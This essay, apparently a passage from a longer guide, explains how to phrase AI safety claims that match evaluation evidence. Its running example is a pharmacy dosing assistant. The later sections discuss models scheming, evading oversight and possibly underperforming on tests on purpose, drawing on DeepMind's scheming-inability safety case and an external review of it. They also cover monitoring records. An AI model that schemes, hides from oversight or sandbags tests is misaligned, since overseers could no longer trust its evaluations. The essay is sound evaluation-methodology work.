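Writing out the claim also raises the question of whose limit counts, since a safe dose for most adults can be too much for someone with kidney disease. Some questions have no right answer yet, such as how much of a medicine to give a child whose age and weight the customer hasn't mentioned. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, the first question is whether the requested measurement is defined for the case at hand. If it isn't, the reply shouldn't count as a pass.

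The measured property, written the same way, looks quite different.

| | Claimed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Any question about a dose, in any language | 600 questions by pharmacists, in English |
| Customers | Anyone | Adults who mention no illness |
| Point in the conversation | Any | First message |
| Replies | Every reply the assistant could give | One reply, with sampling turned off |
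| "Safe" | Within the limit for that customer | Within the standard adult limit, according to another model |
| "Helpful" | True of the same reply | Rated on 200 other questions |

The next step is to describe a system that passes and breaks the claim. Such a system always exists in theory, but one that nobody is likely to build is a poor reason to reject the claim. The useful examples are ordinary ones:

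- An assistant that refuses every question about doses would never exceed a limit, and it could still be helpful on general questions.
- An assistant that gives an unsafe dose for one question in 1,000 would have a 55% chance of passing.
- An assistant that gives way when a customer insists would pass, because no question in the test had a follow-up.
- An assistant that gives everyone the standard adult dose would pass, because no customer in the test had kidney disease.

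The developer can rule out the refusing assistant by reading a few replies. The assistant that gives everyone the same dose is more worrying, since a developer could easily build it by accident. The linking assumption that excludes it is that the assistant lowers the dose when a customer mentions a condition that requires it. A useful linking assumption describes a behaviour that someone can look for. "The test was representative" is too vague, because nobody can check it without first deciding in what respect.

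Evidence about an assumption can come from examining how the system works, as well as from another test. Here, the developer finds that the assistant looks up every dose in a database. This is decent evidence that customers can't talk it into a higher dose. But the database has only one adult dose per medicine, which is evidence against the assumption about kidney disease.

In the last step, the developer uses all three options. They measure the behaviour they now suspect, with 300 new questions from customers who mention kidney disease, and 27 of the replies (9%) exceed the limit for those customers. They rerun the original 600 questions with the website's normal sampling and get two unsafe replies, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% for similar questions. They have no budget for other languages or long conversations, so they remove these from the claim. The new version reads:

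"We asked 600 questions in English about adult doses, under the website's normal settings. Two replies (0.3%) exceeded the recommended maximum, and the 95% upper bound for similar questions is about 1%. When customers mentioned kidney disease, 27 of 300 replies were unsafe. We have not tested other languages or follow-up questions."

This wording is less useful for advertising, but the chain can act on it, for instance by sending anyone who mentions kidney disease to a pharmacist. If the developer adds kidney doses to the database instead, the 9% figure no longer describes the product, so they need to repeat that test, preferably with new questions.

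The procedure depends on someone thinking of the right counterexample. A developer who never thinks of kidney disease will finish all six steps and still publish the original sentence. Developers also have little incentive to look hard for one, so it helps to give the third step to someone who gains nothing from the claim.

### Wordings for each form of the gap

The table uses the same assistant. Each supported sentence is true on the evidence described above.

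| Form of the gap | Unsupported | Supported | Measurement that would close the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for every case | "Doses are safe for all 12 groups of medicines." | "Across 12 groups of medicines, two of 600 replies exceeded the limit." | About 300 questions on each group, with a separate rate for each |
| One attempt for many | "Customers can't get an unsafe dose by asking again." | "Two of 600 replies exceeded the limit when we asked each question once." | Ten attempts per question, with rewording, and the share of questions with any unsafe reply |
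| Separate properties for joint ones | "Replies about doses are safe and helpful." | "Two of 600 replies about doses were unsafe. In another test, 184 of 200 general answers were helpful." | Both marks on the same replies, and a count of those that pass both |
| Top choice for the whole distribution | "The assistant won't give an unsafe dose in reply to these questions." | "With sampling turned off, none of the 600 replies exceeded the limit." | Many sampled replies to each question, under the website's settings |
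| No failures seen for no failures | "The assistant never exceeds the limit." | "With sampling turned off, we saw no failures in 600 questions. The 95% upper bound for similar questions is 0.5%." | About 3,000 questions without a failure, for a bound of 0.1% |
| Test conditions for all conditions | "The assistant is safe on our website." | "On first messages in English, written by pharmacists, two of 600 replies exceeded the limit." | Pharmacists' checks of a random sample of real conversations during a supervised trial |

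How much a claim suffers from a difference between test and deployment depends on its type, as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) explains. A claim that a model *can* do something stays true of the test conditions, whatever the model does elsewhere. A claim that a failure rate is below some limit survives if the test was harsher than real use. A claim about how often something happens in deployment is the most exposed, and the paper measures its exposure by the difference

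ED = rate in the test − rate in deployment

In its example, a model schemes (secretly pursues its own aims) in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in deployment. The claim holds if the deployment rate is at most five percentage points above the test rate. If other evidence suggests that test conditions suppress scheming by 20 points, the deployment rate is about 25% and the claim is false. A developer can publish this five-point margin with the result, so readers know how wrong the linking assumption can be before the claim fails.

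Yu and colleagues recommend "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" instead of "probability", which readers may take as a prediction about real use. To estimate exposure in real use, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of the benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of its hateful or toxic ones. Given their estimates of how common each kind of request is, it would fail to refuse a self-harm request about once in 91,000 queries and a hateful one about once in 15,000. The linking assumption is that the model refuses real requests in each category about as often as those in the benchmark.

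A claim that uses a benchmark's category name can also be too broad, since benchmarks define categories such as "privacy" and "hate" differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell advise checking claims about illegal activity, malware or financial advice on at least two benchmarks. They suggest human review or further calibration of the judge for categories where the benchmarks agree least, such as privacy.

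### What proposed reporting standards ask for

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. But Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that such rules often don't specify what makes an evaluation valid evidence for a claim, so developers largely choose the prompts, the judge and the threshold themselves.

Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Adoption would be voluntary. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton, urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective of evaluation, alongside accuracy. The best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover the interpretation of results,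 which is the step where evaluators turn a measurement into a claim.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a more specific standard, under which evaluators would write a *threat model* before they run an attack test. The threat model defines what counts as a successful attack, which goals attackers have and how common each is, and what resources and information they can use. Evaluators would also state how the scores for individual replies combine into an overall score. Two success rates are then comparable if it makes sense to compare the true values they estimate and if each test measures its own value validly. Under this standard, the developer of the pharmacy assistant would have had to decide whose limit defines an unsafe dose. The standard does not cover how many questions to ask or what a clean result would prove.

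Kaur proposes a template for reporting the results of attack tests, with 22 entries for each kind of harm and each model. The entries include the exact numbers of failures and trials, what counts as one trial, how many replies the evaluator sampled per prompt, how strongly those replies are correlated, and an upper bound on the failure rate. The template also includes a fixed list of claims, from which the evaluator reports the strongest one the result supports. The pharmacy test had no failures in 600 questions, which lowers the odds of a 1% failure rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 20. The developer could claim a tenfold reduction in those odds, but not a hundredfold one.

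Kaur is optimistic in writing that the template requires only data a laboratory already holds. One entry is the attack's success rate against a model known to be unsafe, which Kaur says almost no laboratory reports. Another is the distance between the test prompts and each kind of real traffic, including attacks, for which public data are lacking.

Neither proposal would stop a developer from trying several judges and reporting the most flattering result. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore ask developers to report the full scoring setup, including the judge's version, instructions, examples and threshold. Developers would also list the alternatives they considered and show how much each one changes the score.

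A different approach keeps a separate guarantee for each situation alongside the overall one. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) developed it in *CUBICS* for machine-learning components such as a car's pedestrian detector. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dusk or clear daylight. A contract then sets out assumptions about how often each situation occurs and guarantees how reliably the detector works in each. The overall guarantee is the average of these guarantees, weighted by how often each situation occurs. When it is uncertain which situation the car is in, the method splits the evidence between them. For example, if fog is 80% likely and clear weather 20%, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure in clear weather.

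On a set of driving photographs, a detector found 65% of the people overall and 65% of those in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate was 25%, based on only 22 people. Combining the estimates for each situation gave the same overall estimate as pooling all the data, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because the method accounted for how little data some situations had.

Herd and colleagues did not test language models, which face situations that are harder to list than weather and time of day. A contract for the pharmacy assistant could have separate guarantees by age, language and kidney function, but only if someone thought to include kidney function.

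Another problem is that two evaluations can report the same result when one kept detailed records and the other kept little more than a pass mark. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a score for how much of the evidence behind an agent's decision survives, measured for each of eight properties. They include what the agent did, what it had permission to do, what its monitor saw, and whether someone could rerun the decision under changed conditions. The headline score is the lowest among the properties that the claim depends on, since one missing record can make a claim impossible to check. An evaluator can also return a verdict of "insufficient evidence".

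The software released so far uses a simpler score from twelve checks. Four sets of records that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and none had everything needed for a rerun. Solozobov also defines an "overclaim gap", the difference in headline scores between two evaluations that report the same outcome, but has not yet measured it. A reviewer can check a claim that scores high, but the claim may still be false. Good records are still useful when a standard changes. If the pharmacy developer had kept only the marks, nobody could later re-mark the 600 replies against a stricter limit.

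### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that they are now part of leading AI developers' safety policies. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as that a model can't cause severe harm, and breaks it down into narrower claims until each rests on evidence, often test results. If a result supports only a weaker property than the claim above it requires, every claim further up is weaker too, although the argument still looks complete.

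Google DeepMind published a safety case for the claim that its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to the case, the model would need two abilities to cause such harm: *stealth*, the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans could, and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind concluded from its tests that the model lacked at least one of them. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had six people examine the argument for about a day a week over three months.

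They judged that the tests moderately support the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed. The tests only weakly support the claim the argument needs, that the model lacks these abilities in deployment. One of the missing pieces was evidence that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

The model must have both abilities to be dangerous, which is supposed to provide a safety margin. But if both test results depend on the same linking assumption, such as that the model tries its best on tests, both can be wrong at once, and the margin may disappear. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's case, lists a problem of this kind among its open objections, because two of its claims rest on the same method of testing. It treats many such objections as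 less serious in its own case, because that case also relies on safeguards that limit what a capable model could do.

The other part of DeepMind's argument, that severe harm requires stealth, is a linking assumption, and Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, though nobody was hiding anything. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error at Knight Capital, is weaker because it cost more than $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion for severe harm. Both events show that one accepted change can cause losses this large, but because they were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model would find such an opening.

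The reviewers also wrote *counter-cases*, structured arguments against relying on the safety case. Writing these is the third step of the procedure, done by outsiders on a larger scale. They could do it because DeepMind had set out its argument and some of its possible flaws unusually clearly. They could not tell whether the company had used the case in a deployment decision or had meant it only as research.

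Putting a number on each piece of evidence may not be a practical way to calculate how much confidence the whole case deserves. Kaur suggests that a case would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than its combined evidence allows, but doubts whether this idea would work for real cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments. Barrett and colleagues compared how likely the results would be if each claim were true or false, but published only verbal ratings because the numbers were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

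### Objections to stricter wording

A developer can follow this procedure without a worst-case guarantee, as long as they don't claim to have one. This answers some developers' objection that a rule against claiming more than the evidence supports amounts to a ban on safety claims, since no model can meet a worst-case standard and nobody can test every prompt. Sometimes the developer can also change the system so that a worst-case claim becomes checkable. If the pharmacy assistant could state doses only by displaying entries from a table of 400 medicines, three age groups and two levels of kidney function, pharmacists could check all 2,400 entries. The developer could then support the claim "Every dose in the table is within the limit", but would still need to test whether the assistant always picks the right entry.

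A detailed claim can come with a short summary for buyers who are too busy to read it all. Kaur's template would produce 352 entries for a model tested on 16 kinds of harm, and those entries are for people who check claims. For everyone else, "No unsafe doses in 600 English test questions; kidney disease not tested" is only 12 words long, and it would have warned the pharmacy chain about its biggest risk. Anthropic's summary of its computer-use test didn't mention that results were below Opus 5's, and doing so would have added six words. Benchmark designers could help by stating what their tests leave out. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 benchmarks did this.

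Breaking results down into groups leaves less data for each. If an evaluator spread 600 prompts evenly over 16 topics and seven languages, each combination would get about five. Small differences between groups would be hard to detect with so few, but large ones can show up in very little data. The detector in the driving study found only five of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. If its true detection rate there were 65%, and the cases were independent, it would find five or fewer about once in 16,000 tries. The evidence is weaker than that, since several people may appear in the same photograph and the researchers picked out this situation from many. It is still enough to justify keeping the car out of fog at dawn and dusk until someone collects more data.

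A single case is not enough to support a conclusion. The same data contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Herd and colleagues estimate a 33% success rate for such cases, but this figure comes mostly from their starting assumption of 50%, and they report its high uncertainty.

Evaluators can also get more out of limited data with *mixed models*, which estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every AI system together. NIST recommends considering them, and found that they gave more precise estimates than simple averages in tests on 22 language models. They can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two reasoning tasks, a set of language models averaged about 83%, but their answers to each question were more consistent on one task than on the other. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions,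 such as that question difficulties follow a common pattern. That assumption may not hold for a group of questions unlike all the others, which may be the most important group.

The opposite complaint is that critics underrate what benchmarks show. Kaur compares this with medicine, where regulators once treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, until disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Researchers kept running trials afterward, but the trials had to be large enough to support their claims, with plans registered in advance.

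Careful wording can therefore make a claim stronger as well as weaker. "The assistant performed well in testing" is safe to publish but gives the pharmacy chain almost nothing to rely on. The original test supports the much more informative claim that, with sampling turned off, an assistant that gave an unsafe dose for 1% of such questions would have had only a 0.24% chance of passing. If a developer adds "results may not generalise" to every number without saying where they might fail, the chain can't tell that adult doses look good but kidney disease is a problem.
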